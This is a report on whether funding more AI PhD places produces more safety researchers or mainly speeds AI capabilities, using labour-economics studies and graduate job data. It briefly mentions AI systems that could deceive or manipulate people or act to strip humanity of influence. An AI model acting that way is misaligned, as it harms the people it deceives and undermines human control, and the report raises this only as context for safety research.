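# Do More AI PhD Places Produce More Safety Researchers, and Do They Speed Up AI?

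## The question and the path from a funded place to a working researcher

A PhD in artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual training for people who go on to lead research in the field. Governments, universities, companies and charities cover most students' stipends and fees, so they largely determine how many people can train. Some graduates later work on making AI systems safe, some make the systems more capable, and others leave research. A funder who wants more safety researchers therefore faces a difficult choice, because funding more PhD places may also speed up AI progress, and both effects appear years after the money is spent.

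The disagreement appears in a May 2021 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have long discussed AI risk. One user, Rudi C, had read advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do good, and understood it to mean that safety research was short of people with PhDs from top universities. Rudi C argued that universities can only train as many AI PhDs as somebody pays for, so funding more positions had to be the main way to increase their number, even if it took years to work. Another participant doubted that money was the constraint, estimating that funders had $5–10 billion ready for promising safety projects and could not find enough of them.

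Another reply disputed this reading of 80,000 Hours' advice. 80,000 Hours had asked readers whether they could get into a top-five graduate school because admission is a rough sign of ability, and had added that leading research centres did not require a PhD. Awarding more degrees does not increase the number of able people. The writer also thought more AI PhDs could speed up AI in general, and counted that as a harm.

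The effect of more funded places depends largely on whether a PhD trains researchers or merely identifies them, and there is evidence for both. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme probably needs a first-author workshop paper and a contribution to a major conference paper, so admissions committees are choosing among people who already do research. But the same guide also says that the main benefit of a PhD is practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and that the vast majority of research leads have a PhD. The 2021 reply also lends some support to Rudi C, since it says that many people with the ability for a top programme do something else instead. If some of them do so because they can't get a funded place, more places would bring them in.

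People still seem scarcer than vacancies, at least for senior roles. Some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, as 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes, but few have what employers want, and those few tend to get several offers. This fits Rudi C's premise better than the conclusion, since new graduates don't yet have the research experience these employers are looking for.

80,000 Hours argue that future AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they aim at things people do not want, and that such systems could carry out plans to deprive humanity of its influence over the world. On this view, faster AI progress is harmful because each advance in capability that comes before safety researchers have workable methods leaves them less time to develop them. Others welcome faster progress. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, published its first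 AI strategy in February 2026, with £1.6 billion for AI over four years and a commitment to more doctoral routes designed jointly with businesses. UKRI expects it to bring better health care, new jobs and economic growth. Readers who agree would see training capabilities researchers as a large part of what the money is for.

### What a PhD is and who pays for it

Most current AI is machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A PhD in machine learning takes five to six years in the US, starting with about two years of classes followed by research. In the UK it usually takes four years, and students do research throughout. The student writes either one long study of a topic or a collection of related papers. According to *Machine Learning PhDs*, an older guide from 80,000 Hours, students spend most of their time programming, doing mathematics,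 reading papers and discussing ideas with collaborators.

The supervisor, or adviser in American usage, is the student's main mentor. A good one helps the student find a question worth several years, reads the work and says what is wrong with it. According to 80,000 Hours, famous supervisors often have more money and better connections but may be too busy to give feedback. A foundation can pay for another student next year, but it cannot produce another experienced supervisor by then, so a department may reach its supervision capacity (the number of students its supervisors can train well) before it runs out of funding.

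PhD students are funded in several ways. In a research assistantship, a supervisor pays the student from a grant to work on the funded project. A teaching assistant earns a stipend by teaching undergraduates. A fellowship is awarded to the student, and many fellows can therefore work with a supervisor who has no money to spare. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, asks new research doctorate recipients for their main source of support. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* covers 2,217 people who earned computing doctorates in 2024. Of these, 57.7% named research assistantships or traineeships, 15.9% teaching, 14.9% fellowships and similar awards, 7.5% their own resources, and 4.0% an employer or some other source. These figures cover all of computing, not only AI.

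Whether a student is funded by a grant or a fellowship affects who picks the topic. A student on a grant broadly works on what the supervisor promised the funder, while a student with a fellowship has more freedom. Well over half of American computing doctoral students rely mainly on assistantships, so the interests of supervisors and their funders probably influence thesis topics more than students' own interests do. About three in five of the 2024 graduates held temporary visas, so a fellowship open only to citizens would exclude most of the people American departments train. NCSES found that only 11.4% of these visa holders relied mainly on fellowships, compared with 20.0% of citizens and permanent residents.

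Company money can be substantial, but it is hard to see in such figures because a student on a company's fellowship may well tick "fellowship". Amazon valued its AI PhD programme at $68 million over the academic years 2025–26 and 2026–27, for more than 100 students at nine American universities. About $20 million of that is funding for students, at $1.1 million per university per year, and the other $48 million is credit for Amazon's cloud computers.

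### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, and to find, measure or limit the harm they could do. One example is interpretability, in which researchers study why a system does what it does and try to explain it in terms people can understand. Another is testing whether a new model has dangerous abilities, such as deceiving or manipulating people.

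Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. A student does capabilities research by improving the general quality of the text or images that a model generates, or by designing more efficient infrastructure for running large models, which is one of the subjects Amazon's fellows work on.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as a way of getting systems to do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a researcher who worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 defends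 having done so, partly because the skills involved will be useful for later safety methods too. The researcher concedes that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, but denies that the method had done much for companies' profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A baffled commenter replied that RLHF was roughly all that separated ChatGPT from the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success had been worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, though that figure is a guess. They disagreed about how chatbots would have fared without RLHF, which nobody can observe. A student who wrote a thesis on the method in 2019 counts at least partly as both a safety researcher and a capabilities researcher.

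A spillover is a gain in capabilities that results from work meant as safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as an example, since efforts to make a model more truthful can predictably make it more capable in general. As a remedy, it proposes that safety researchers report the effect of their work on capabilities as well as on safety.

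Spillovers make it risky to count safety researchers by job title. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes "safety by association", in which people treat work as relevant to safety because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. 80,000 Hours also notes that plenty of useful academic work, such as research on inputs designed to fool a model, carries no safety label. A count by label will therefore include some people it should leave out and miss others, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

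### General and targeted places

A general place is a funded place open to any AI subject. Amazon's programme is close to this. The universities chose the fellows, though Amazon asked them to favour work with a substantial impact on practical problems. A targeted place is one the funder reserves for safety research or for students committed to it.

The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship is a clear example of the targeted kind. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. Under the rules in the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, raising the general competence of AI systems counts as safety research only if it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, such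 as human extinction. Fellows must also give half of their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that the institute considers to be racing towards human-level AI without pushing for strong binding regulation. These companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the condition applies even to fellows who join a safety team there. The institute would therefore count a graduate who joined one of those teams as a loss, although most observers would count them as a success for safety. The institute is reassessing the programme and accepted no applications in autumn 2026.

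Much public money falls between the two kinds. In 2023 UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 AI doctoral centres, with a further £110 million from partners in cash or in kind. Most of the centres tie their students to a field of application, such as health care, farming or the environment. One, at York, focuses on the safety assurance of autonomous systems. Its students' work counts as safety research under the definition above, but perhaps not under the Future of Life Institute's, which excludes work like preventing collisions between self-driving cars unless it serves that larger plan. UKRI's newer round combines AI and data science with bioscience. It is worth more than £40 million and will pay for over 320 studentships from 2026, or roughly £125,000 each.

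### From 100 places to a number of researchers

Only a fraction of funded PhD places lead to working researchers, because some are lost at each step along the way. Suppose a government pays for 100 new general places. All the numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Of the 100 students, 25 would have earned an AI doctorate anyway, on a supervisor's grant or at another university, and 15 never finish. That leaves 60 additional PhDs, meaning graduates who would not have earned an AI doctorate without the new funding. Economic studies of past funding increases help estimate this number. Of these 60 graduates, 15 leave research for fields such as software engineering or finance, and 45 stay. Graduate records give some evidence on this split. Of the 45 who stay, 27 do capabilities research, 6 do safety research, and 12 do neither (they might use existing AI methods to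 study crop disease). Head counts and surveys of the safety field help estimate how many do safety research.

The safety share is the fraction of additional PhDs who go on to do safety research, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. The capabilities share is 27 out of 60, or 45%. So:

added safety researchers = places × additional PhDs per place × safety share = 100 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 6

added capabilities researchers = places × additional PhDs per place × capabilities share = 100 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 27

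The middle term, 0.60, is the number of additional PhDs each place produces. It appears in both lines, so it affects the size of the effect but not the ratio. If it were 0.30, the scheme would add 3 safety researchers and 13.5 capabilities researchers, which is still 4.5 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on the two shares and on the exchange rate, the number of added capabilities researchers whose harm is judged to cancel the benefit of one added safety researcher. Because a head count doesn't measure progress, the evidence on how much the 27 capabilities researchers added at 0.60 would change the pace of AI comes from natural experiments on the supply of scientists and from models of AI research.

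The same chain is incomplete for targeted places, because the fellowship may lead some students who would have earned a doctorate anyway to change subject. These students are not additional PhDs, but each one who moves from capabilities to safety adds one safety researcher and removes one capabilities researcher. The table, again with invented numbers, assumes that 10 of the 25 do this.

| | 100 general places | 100 targeted places |
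|---|---|---|
| Additional PhDs | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, still in research | 45 | 45 |
| – in safety research | 6 | 33 |
| – in capabilities research | 27 | 8 |
| – in other research | 12 | 4 |
| Students who switch from capabilities to safety | 0 | 10 |
| Net change in safety researchers | +6 | +43 |
| Net change in capabilities researchers | +27 | −2 |

The negative number in the last row depends entirely on the ten who switch. If they would have written safety theses without the fellowship, the targeted scheme adds 33 safety researchers and 8 capabilities researchers. The Future of Life Institute partly guards against this by accepting students already enrolled on a PhD only if they would not otherwise have funding to work on safety. New applicants need only plan to work on safety, and some of them would presumably have done so with other funding.

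## Economic studies of whether more funded places produce more PhDs

In the invented scheme of 100 general places, each place produced 0.60 additional PhDs. Economists were debating the real number long before AI became a large field, mostly using data on physicists, engineers and biologists. Some of their theories suggest that extra money could produce hardly any new researchers.

### When money raises pay instead of numbers

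When a government suddenly spends much more on research, roughly the same people are available for a while, because new researchers take years to train. Most research spending goes on salaries, so employers use the extra money to compete for these people, and their pay rises. Economists call such a supply inelastic, meaning that the number of people doing the job changes little when the pay changes. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to show that government spending on research and development (R&D) raises scientists' wages significantly. He concluded that standard estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also have to pay more for the same researchers.

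During the defence build-up of the early 1980s, federal R&D spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee's estimates, as reported in Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on Goolsbee's work. Newer data also suggest that the number of researchers responds little to what research pays. *Defensive Hiring* covers American patents from 1970 to 2019 and uses their market value as a measure of that pay. When patents in a field became 1% more valuable, only 0.14% more inventors applied for patents there, and the response was weaker after 1995.

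Romer, an economist then at Stanford, accepted Goolsbee's result and asked how a government should respond. Spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so raising spending alone may only raise pay. For 20 years, the American government had subsidised the demand for scientists through tax credits and grants to companies. Romer wanted it to subsidise the supply as well, by paying for people to train.

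Romer thinks universities are a large part of the reason supply responds so little. Students can't react to salaries they don't know about, and when his research assistant began applications to 60 leading science and engineering departments, none sent salary figures for its graduates. Seven of ten business schools included them in their application packs. Yet PhD numbers rose when universities opened more positions. Universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural sciences and engineering in the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreign students doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Universities were therefore able to fill the new positions, but mostly with students from abroad.

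Romer also proposed a new fellowship that would pay $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study in any science or engineering programme the student chose. The government would offer it to randomly chosen school leavers who had passed an advanced calculus exam. Comparing them with those who passed but were not chosen would have directly measured how many additional PhDs the fellowship produced, because the two groups would have differed only by chance.

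Goolsbee's result therefore doesn't show what effect a funded place has. If a department turns away good applicants because it can't pay them, another stipend adds another student, even if people respond little to salaries. But when those students eventually enter the job market, they affect what the next students decide.

### Shortages and gluts

The economist Richard Freeman described this effect in 1976 in what became known as the cobweb model. An appendix to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains that students choose a subject based on what it pays today, but they reach the job market years later, together with everyone else who made the same choice.

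The numbers in this example are invented. A field produces 1,000 new PhDs a year, who start on $100,000. Each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 5 more students and leads employers to hire 10 fewer graduates. Then new companies enter the field, and employers want 300 more graduates at any given salary. Training new PhDs takes years, so pay rises by $30,000, at which point employers want only the 1,000 graduates available. Employers complain of a shortage, and the $130,000 salaries attract 150 more new PhD students than usual.

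When the 1,150 students in this first cohort graduate, employers will not hire all of them at $130,000, so pay falls to $115,000 and people complain of a glut. The second cohort chooses the field while pay is $115,000, so only 1,075 students enter, and pay is $122,500 when they graduate. Each cohort's size is closer to 1,100 than the last, until the field settles at 1,100 graduates a year earning $120,000.

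Suppose a foundation responds to the original shortage by paying for 100 extra places in every cohort, and everyone who fills one finishes the PhD and would not have trained otherwise.

| | No scheme | 100 extra places per cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when the first cohort chooses | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Graduates in the first cohort | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Pay when they graduate | $115,000 | $105,000 |
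| Graduates in the second cohort | 1,075 | 1,125 |
| Pay when they graduate | $122,500 | $117,500 |

The scheme adds 100 graduates to the first cohort but only 50 to the second, because the larger first cohort lowers pay, which leads 50 other people to decide against a PhD. In the long run it adds about 67 a year. The fraction depends on the numbers I chose for students and employers, but it stays below one as long as more graduates mean lower pay and lower pay puts some students off. A study that counts graduates soon after a funding increase would miss this effect of lower pay.

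Real students are probably less short-sighted than this. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fits the American data on engineers. Such students avoid a subject if they see that many others are already studying it, so the swings are smaller. The question remains open, because *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* reports that a cobweb model of career choice fits the data almost as well. Immigration also shortens the cycle, because employers can bring in trained engineers within about a year.

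Ryoo and Rosen also found that enrolment in engineering is very sensitive to career prospects. This seems to contradict Goolsbee, but both findings can be true because training takes time. Higher pay may add almost no physicists this year but many in eight years.

Both models describe engineers, most of whom need only a bachelor's degree. PhDs differ because a research grant creates work for doctoral students whether or not anyone wants to employ them afterwards, as the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) points out. A university can therefore keep taking on students during a glut of PhDs, as long as it has grants and willing applicants.

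### What happened when governments paid for more students

*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly estimating how funding affects the number of PhDs. It uses data on nearly everyone who has earned an American PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) since 1950, and on who paid for their training. The evidence suggests that when the government funds one more PhD trainee, the number of PhDs rises by roughly one.

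Shvadron and colleagues use differences in government support between agencies and over time, because comparing funded and unfunded students could not show whether funding produces more PhDs. The students who win funding are often the ones most likely to finish anyway. Budgets for defence, health and energy grow in different years, often for reasons unrelated to how many people want a PhD. If PhD numbers rise in the areas an agency supports when it pays for more trainees, and don't rise elsewhere, the funding is a likely cause. The total would hardly have changed if universities had merely used the government's money for students they were going to pay for themselves.

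Several things could still make the estimate too high. Agencies may spend more on a subject when it becomes exciting, as AI is now, and an exciting subject attracts students with or without the money. An agency that pays for more trainees may also pay for more staff and equipment, which help a department take more students. And if a new place draws a student from chemistry into materials science, one subject gains a PhD and the other loses one, so a comparison between subjects would overstate the gain. Errors in the records of who paid for whom would tend to lower the estimate.

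Because the data cover graduates, the one-for-one ratio probably leaves out funded students who never finish. If the effect were truly one-for-one, the number of students in the invented scheme who would have earned a doctorate anyway would fall from 25 to about zero. With the same 15 dropouts, the scheme would then produce about 85 additional PhDs instead of 60.

In *Federal Research Funding and STEM Education*, Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya (2026) studied research grants at 200 American universities from 1971 to 2016. They used a triple-difference design, which compares universities, years and subjects at once. They tested whether STEM degrees grew more at universities whose federal funding grew more, then subtracted the same comparison for subjects outside STEM. The subtraction removes the effect of a university's general growth, which would also increase the number of history doctorates.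 It cannot remove the effect of a university's decision to build up its science departments in particular, which might bring in both grants and students.

By this method, federal grants account for 27.4% of STEM doctorates and 14.7% of undergraduate STEM degrees. They account for only 6.3% of doctoral programmes, so most of the extra PhDs seem to come from larger intakes in programmes that would have existed anyway. The effects are mostly in biology and engineering, which the largest funders prioritise, so they are a weaker guide to computing.

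Research funding may be an expensive way to produce PhDs. *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007) finds that an extra $100 million of federal research funding for astronomy is associated with 40 to 50 more PhDs four years later. That is at least $2 million per PhD, compared with about £125,000 for each of UKRI's new AI and bioscience studentships. The astronomy figure is only a correlation, and most of the money came from NASA, which presumably spent much of it on spacecraft. Still, many public systems fund students through research. In the US, 69% of full-time graduate researchers with federal support in 2021 received it indirectly, through grants and similar awards, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

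### Whether able applicants run out

More PhDs are worth less to a funder if the extra graduates are much weaker. In the 2021 LessWrong exchange, the person who replied to Rudi C argued that awarding more degrees does not increase the number of able people. One way to check this is to study the Graduate Research Fellowships that the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, has awarded since 1952. The NSF has kept records on more than 200,000 applicants, and over the years it has changed both the number of fellowships and what they pay.

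In *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (2009), Freeman, whose cobweb model was mentioned earlier, Chang and Chiang used those changes to see how students respond. When the stipend rose by 10% relative to what young graduates earned elsewhere, applications rose by 8 to 10%. The number of applicants who scored at least 770 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard admissions test, rose by about 12%. So higher stipends attracted some very able students who would otherwise not have applied, and Freeman and colleagues think some of them would have chosen other careers.

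Giving out more fellowships slightly lowered the winners' average test scores. With 10% more awards, the average fell by 1.1 points on the quantitative test and 2.2 points on the verbal test, on a scale from 200 to 800. Freeman and colleagues also ranked the 2004 applicants by their chance of winning and compared the 50 lowest-ranked winners with the 50 highest-ranked applicants who did not win. The two groups had almost the same quantitative scores, but the winners had noticeably higher verbal scores.

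They then worked out what the NSF could have done with another $10 million a year. Spending it all on new awards would have added 333 fellows to the existing 1,020, with quantitative scores about 5 points lower than the original winners' and verbal scores 29 points lower. Splitting it equally between new awards and higher stipends would have added 146 fellows with almost no change in average scores.

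These results count against the claim that ability is the limit, at least for an expansion of about a third. They are weaker evidence against the version in the 2021 reply, which concerned people who could get into a top-five department. The average winner in the early 2000s scored about 753 out of 800 on the quantitative test, so the test can't do much to separate exceptional applicants from very good ones. The NSF's reviewers also read references and research proposals, and they may have had good reasons for ranking the unsuccessful applicants lower.

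A rise in applications for NSF fellowships doesn't mean an equal rise in PhD students, because a student who doesn't win one can still do a PhD on a supervisor's grant. Freeman and colleagues found that a 10% rise in the stipend was associated with a rise of about 4% in the number of citizens and permanent residents starting graduate study, but they had few years of data and call this result suggestive. Computer science also made up only about 5% of applicants in 1997.

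For AI, the important factor may be how the stipend compares with what students could earn elsewhere. GAO puts the average pay of American graduate researchers at about $36,000 in the 2025 academic year. If technology companies raise starting salaries while stipends don't rise, a PhD becomes less attractive, and a funder may need to pay more per place to attract the same applicants.

### The surplus of biologists

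Additional PhDs do not help much if few of them can find research jobs, as happened in the life sciences. Romer's figures show that between 1973 and 1995, the share of life scientists still in a temporary postdoctoral job three or four years after their PhD rose from 6% to 29%. The share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering after five or six years rose from 11% to 39%. Congress then doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003. The field already had more PhDs than permanent research jobs by then, although people often blame the doubling for the surplus. Ten years after the doubling ended, new bioscience PhDs still faced long postdoctoral training and relatively low starting pay, and students kept enrolling.

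Romer's explanation is that the money was for research, and student numbers rose as a result. A professor with a larger grant needs more people in the laboratory, and doctoral students do much of the work. Across the natural sciences and engineering, the number of recent PhDs working in universities rose from about 17,000 in the early 1980s to 23,000 in 1995, but all of the growth was in temporary and other non-faculty posts. The number in faculty jobs stayed at about 8,500.

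In 1998 a panel of the National Research Council recommended slower growth in the number of life science students. It also wanted to move money from research assistantships to training grants and other support that gives students more control over their education. Opponents replied that nobody knew what the change would do. Romer thought their real worry, which prominent scientists would admit only in private, was that academic science depends on students who work as apprentices to established researchers. Fellowships could help students prepare for existing jobs, but they don't create new ones.

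Records of first jobs show that AI graduates have many more employers outside universities, so a surplus on this scale looks unlikely for AI as a whole. It is more plausible in safety research, where some jobs already draw hundreds of applicants. If targeted places increased much faster than safety jobs, some of the graduates would probably end up in capabilities research.

### Supervisors

In late 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the US could supervise AI research at PhD level. (Tenure-track professors hold permanent posts or are on the way to one.) If each took one more student, 900 more people could be in training at any time. An American PhD takes five to six years, so 150 to 180 more students could start each year. A much larger scheme would need new supervisors, or existing ones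 with time for several more students.

Professors were already short of time. In the computer science departments that answer an annual survey, the number of students rose from about 61,000 in 2011 to about 182,000 in 2020, while the number of tenure-track faculty grew by only 27%. Most of the new students were taking bachelor's or master's degrees and did not need years of individual supervision, and departments hired many teaching-only staff to cope. Even so, the number of students per staff member doubled, from about 14 to 29.

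Universities had not created enough academic posts for the growing number of students, perhaps because they could not afford to. CSET also found some evidence for the common explanation that technology companies hire professors away, but doubted that this was the main cause of the professor shortage. Many new PhDs still wanted academic careers, and about as many entered academia each year as before. A funder can therefore raise supervision capacity by paying for professorships, though this costs more than paying for students and is a much longer commitment.

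This is also a reason for caution about the one-for-one estimate. In the decades Shvadron and colleagues studied, federal research money often paid for laboratories and staff as well as students. A scheme that pays only stipends, in departments whose supervisors are already busy, may add fewer PhDs per place or train students less well. Supervision is even more limited for places reserved for safety research, because only some of the professors who can supervise AI research know enough about safety to supervise a thesis on it.

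### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Recent US admissions figures suggest what may happen when funding becomes less secure. *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, by Miller and Smith, reports that 55 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, after another large fall the year before. It blames cancelled grants, slower awards and proposed budget cuts. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which represents these universities and wants the government to restore stable funding. Some universities now let a department admit new students only if it knows it has the money to support them.

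Applications from American students rose by 3% in the same year, although universities made them fewer offers. This fits Rudi C's premise that funding limits the number of PhDs, since some people wanted places that universities would not pay for. The evidence isn't conclusive, because anxious students may each have applied to more universities. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, which Miller and Smith link to immigration policy and recruitment by other countries. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any fall in foreign student numbers is due to a lack of money rather than a lack of interest.

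Uncertainty about future funding seems to have mattered as well as the amount. Deng (2026), in *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*, reports that the NIH paid out $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, more than in the year before. But Grant Witness, a group that tracks research grants, estimates that the government had ended, frozen or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025, and that courts and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them. A department that admits a PhD student commits to five or six years of funding, so it may turn students away even when this year's budget is larger. For the same reason, a government that funds places one year at a time will probably get fewer new ones than a government that guarantees funding for the whole PhD.

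The experts Undark (2025) interviewed disagreed about how harmful smaller PhD intakes would be. Roy thought smaller intakes might not be bad for academia, given how few faculty jobs there are. Ginther expected serious damage to science and to later economic growth.

The cuts are an imperfect guide to what an expansion would do. A department can stop admitting students in a single year, but it may need several years to hire the supervisors for a larger intake. A 15% cut in funding could therefore reduce admissions by more than a 15% increase would raise them. The admissions figures also do not show how many students will complete PhDs, because most students who started in autumn 2026 will not graduate until the early 2030s.

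Miller and Smith mention AI among the subjects in which universities have turned away highly qualified applicants, but give no separate figures for it. AI may have suffered less than other subjects. The White House wants research funding to favour AI and quantum computing, and Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, told Deng that some of the new federal AI projects look promising. He is also asking more companies for money, including Lockheed Martin and Honda.

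A modest number of new AI places would probably produce additional PhDs, particularly in departments that are turning good applicants away and still have supervisors available. The evidence isn't enough to calculate exactly how many, or to predict much about a programme large enough to double the number of AI students. New places in the US may also be harder to fill than they were in Romer's time, because fewer foreign students are now applying. Foreign students took most of the extra places then and still earn most American computing doctorates.

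## Graduate records on where AI PhDs go

In the invented scheme of 100 general places, the 60 additional PhDs included 27 capabilities researchers and 6 safety researchers. For real graduates, the people who collect records ask mostly about employers, so it is fairly easy to find out whether someone joined a company or a university, but much harder to find out what they work on there.

### First jobs in computing

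The best-known source is the Taulbee Survey, which began in 1974 and covers North American computing departments every year. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Main Survey 2025* (2025) asks departments rather than graduates for the speciality and current job of each person who earned a PhD between July 2024 and June 2025. Staff should enter "unknown" only as a last resort. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 141 of the 226 invited departments and schools replied. Larger and more research-intensive departments may reply more reliably, so the results probably lean towards them.

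The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* covers 2,093 PhD graduates from American departments, which knew what 1,515 of them did next. Of those, 935 (61.7%) went to industry, 488 (32.2%) to academia and 44 (2.9%) to government. The other 48 were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.

That leaves 578 people, or 28% of the total, whose departments did not know. The table shows how far they could move each share.

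| | Share of known outcomes | If none of the 578 went there | If all of the 578 went there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61.7% | 44.7% | 72.3% |
| Academia | 32.2% | 23.3% | 50.9% |
| Government | 2.9% | 2.1% | 29.7% |

These are outer limits, and it is very unlikely that all 578 went to work for the government. If between 40% and 80% of them joined companies, the industry share would be between 56% and 67%. The missing graduates may well have gone into industry more often than the rest, because a new professor has a public web page, which a new employee at a bank usually lacks. But departments may also lose touch with people who move abroad, whatever job they take.

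The shares also change from year to year. Among the 63 departments that answered every year from 2020 to 2025, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. A change of a few points in a single year is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Students fill in the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates as they approach graduation, and more than 90% respond, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Its drawback is that it records plans rather than the jobs graduates end up taking. In NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients*, which covers 2024, 56.5% of computing graduates had a definite job, 19.6% had a postdoctoral position and 22.0% were still looking.

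Of those with a definite job, 63.0% were going to industry. This is close to Taulbee's figures, but partly by coincidence, because NCSES leaves postdocs out of that percentage while Taulbee includes them, nearly all under academia. Adding postdocs back lowers industry's share in the federal data to about 47%, compared with 54% in Taulbee for the same graduating year. Some of the gap probably comes from the students who were still looking and later found jobs in companies.

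### AI graduates alone

All of these figures cover computing as a whole. The 2025 Taulbee report has no job figures for AI, because the Computing Research Association redesigned it and now shows specialities and jobs separately. The latest breakdown is in *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025), which lists 545 people who earned PhDs in AI or machine learning at American and Canadian departments between July 2023 and June 2024. Of the 497 whose jobs the departments knew, 308 (62%) went to industry, 160 (32%) to academia and 10 (2%) to government.

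That industry share is about eight points higher than the 54% for all computing graduates that year. If the same gap held in 2025, around 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry, but this is a guess.

The AI figures are less complete than they look. Departments knew the jobs of all but 48 of the 545 AI graduates. But they gave no speciality for another 545 people (the matching number is a coincidence), and they didn't know the jobs of 406 of those. If AI was as common in this group as among other graduates, the AI count is missing about 160 PhDs.

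It is also unclear who should count as an AI PhD. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, American universities labelled only 205 doctorates "artificial intelligence" in 2022, while they awarded 1,484 in computer science, many of them to people who could work on AI. With a much broader definition that includes applied mathematics, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 6,000 in 2024. (Stanford HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI.)

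Stanford HAI also uses the Taulbee data, and gives two industry shares for the same graduates. In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs took industry jobs in the US or Canada. That is 65% of those who went to industry, academia or government, but 62.75% if the total also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Shares for different years are comparable only if their totals include the same groups.

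Even so, such differences are too small to explain the long-term rise. The *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) puts the share of new North American AI PhDs going to industry at 44.4% in 2010 and 65.7% in 2019. Other figures show a rise from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. Using the narrower total, Stanford HAI finds that the share peaked at 77% in 2022 and fell to 65% in 2024.

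Companies kept hiring about as many AI PhDs during that decline, taking 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. So nearly all of the recent growth in AI PhDs went to academia. Stanford HAI treats this as evidence against the idea that companies are draining academia of experts, but the evidence is weak because it covers only new graduates, not professors who leave. Of the 160 AI graduates who went to academia in the 2024 survey, at least 68 were postdocs, and many of those postdocs will presumably join companies in a few years.

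The recent pattern is at least a reason for funders not to assume that every extra AI graduate goes to a technology company. But it doesn't show what an extra graduate would do, since academic hiring could have grown for reasons unrelated to the number of PhDs.

### Graduates who leave the country

Few PhD graduates of American universities start their careers abroad, though many more leave later. Among the 2025 computing graduates whose location departments knew, 92.9% took a first job in the US.

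Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, followed people who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 1980 and 2019. They used a language model to sort dissertations by title and abstract into 18 technologies that the White House considers critical, including AI. Then they matched the graduates to their later papers, which list each author's institution. A graduate whose papers start to list a university in Seoul, for example, has probably moved to South Korea.

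Between 20% and 30% of the AI graduates left the US within 15 years. Across all STEM subjects, about 10% of graduates left within five years and 25% within 15.

The figures cover only people with at least five matched papers, so graduates who join a company and stop publishing, or join a lab that keeps its results secret, drop out of the data. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, since about three in five AI graduates start in industry. If those who stop publishing are more likely to stay, perhaps because they work for American technology companies, the true rate of leaving is lower. The 15-year figure from Shvadron and colleagues also covers only people who had graduated by 2009, long before today's competition for AI researchers.

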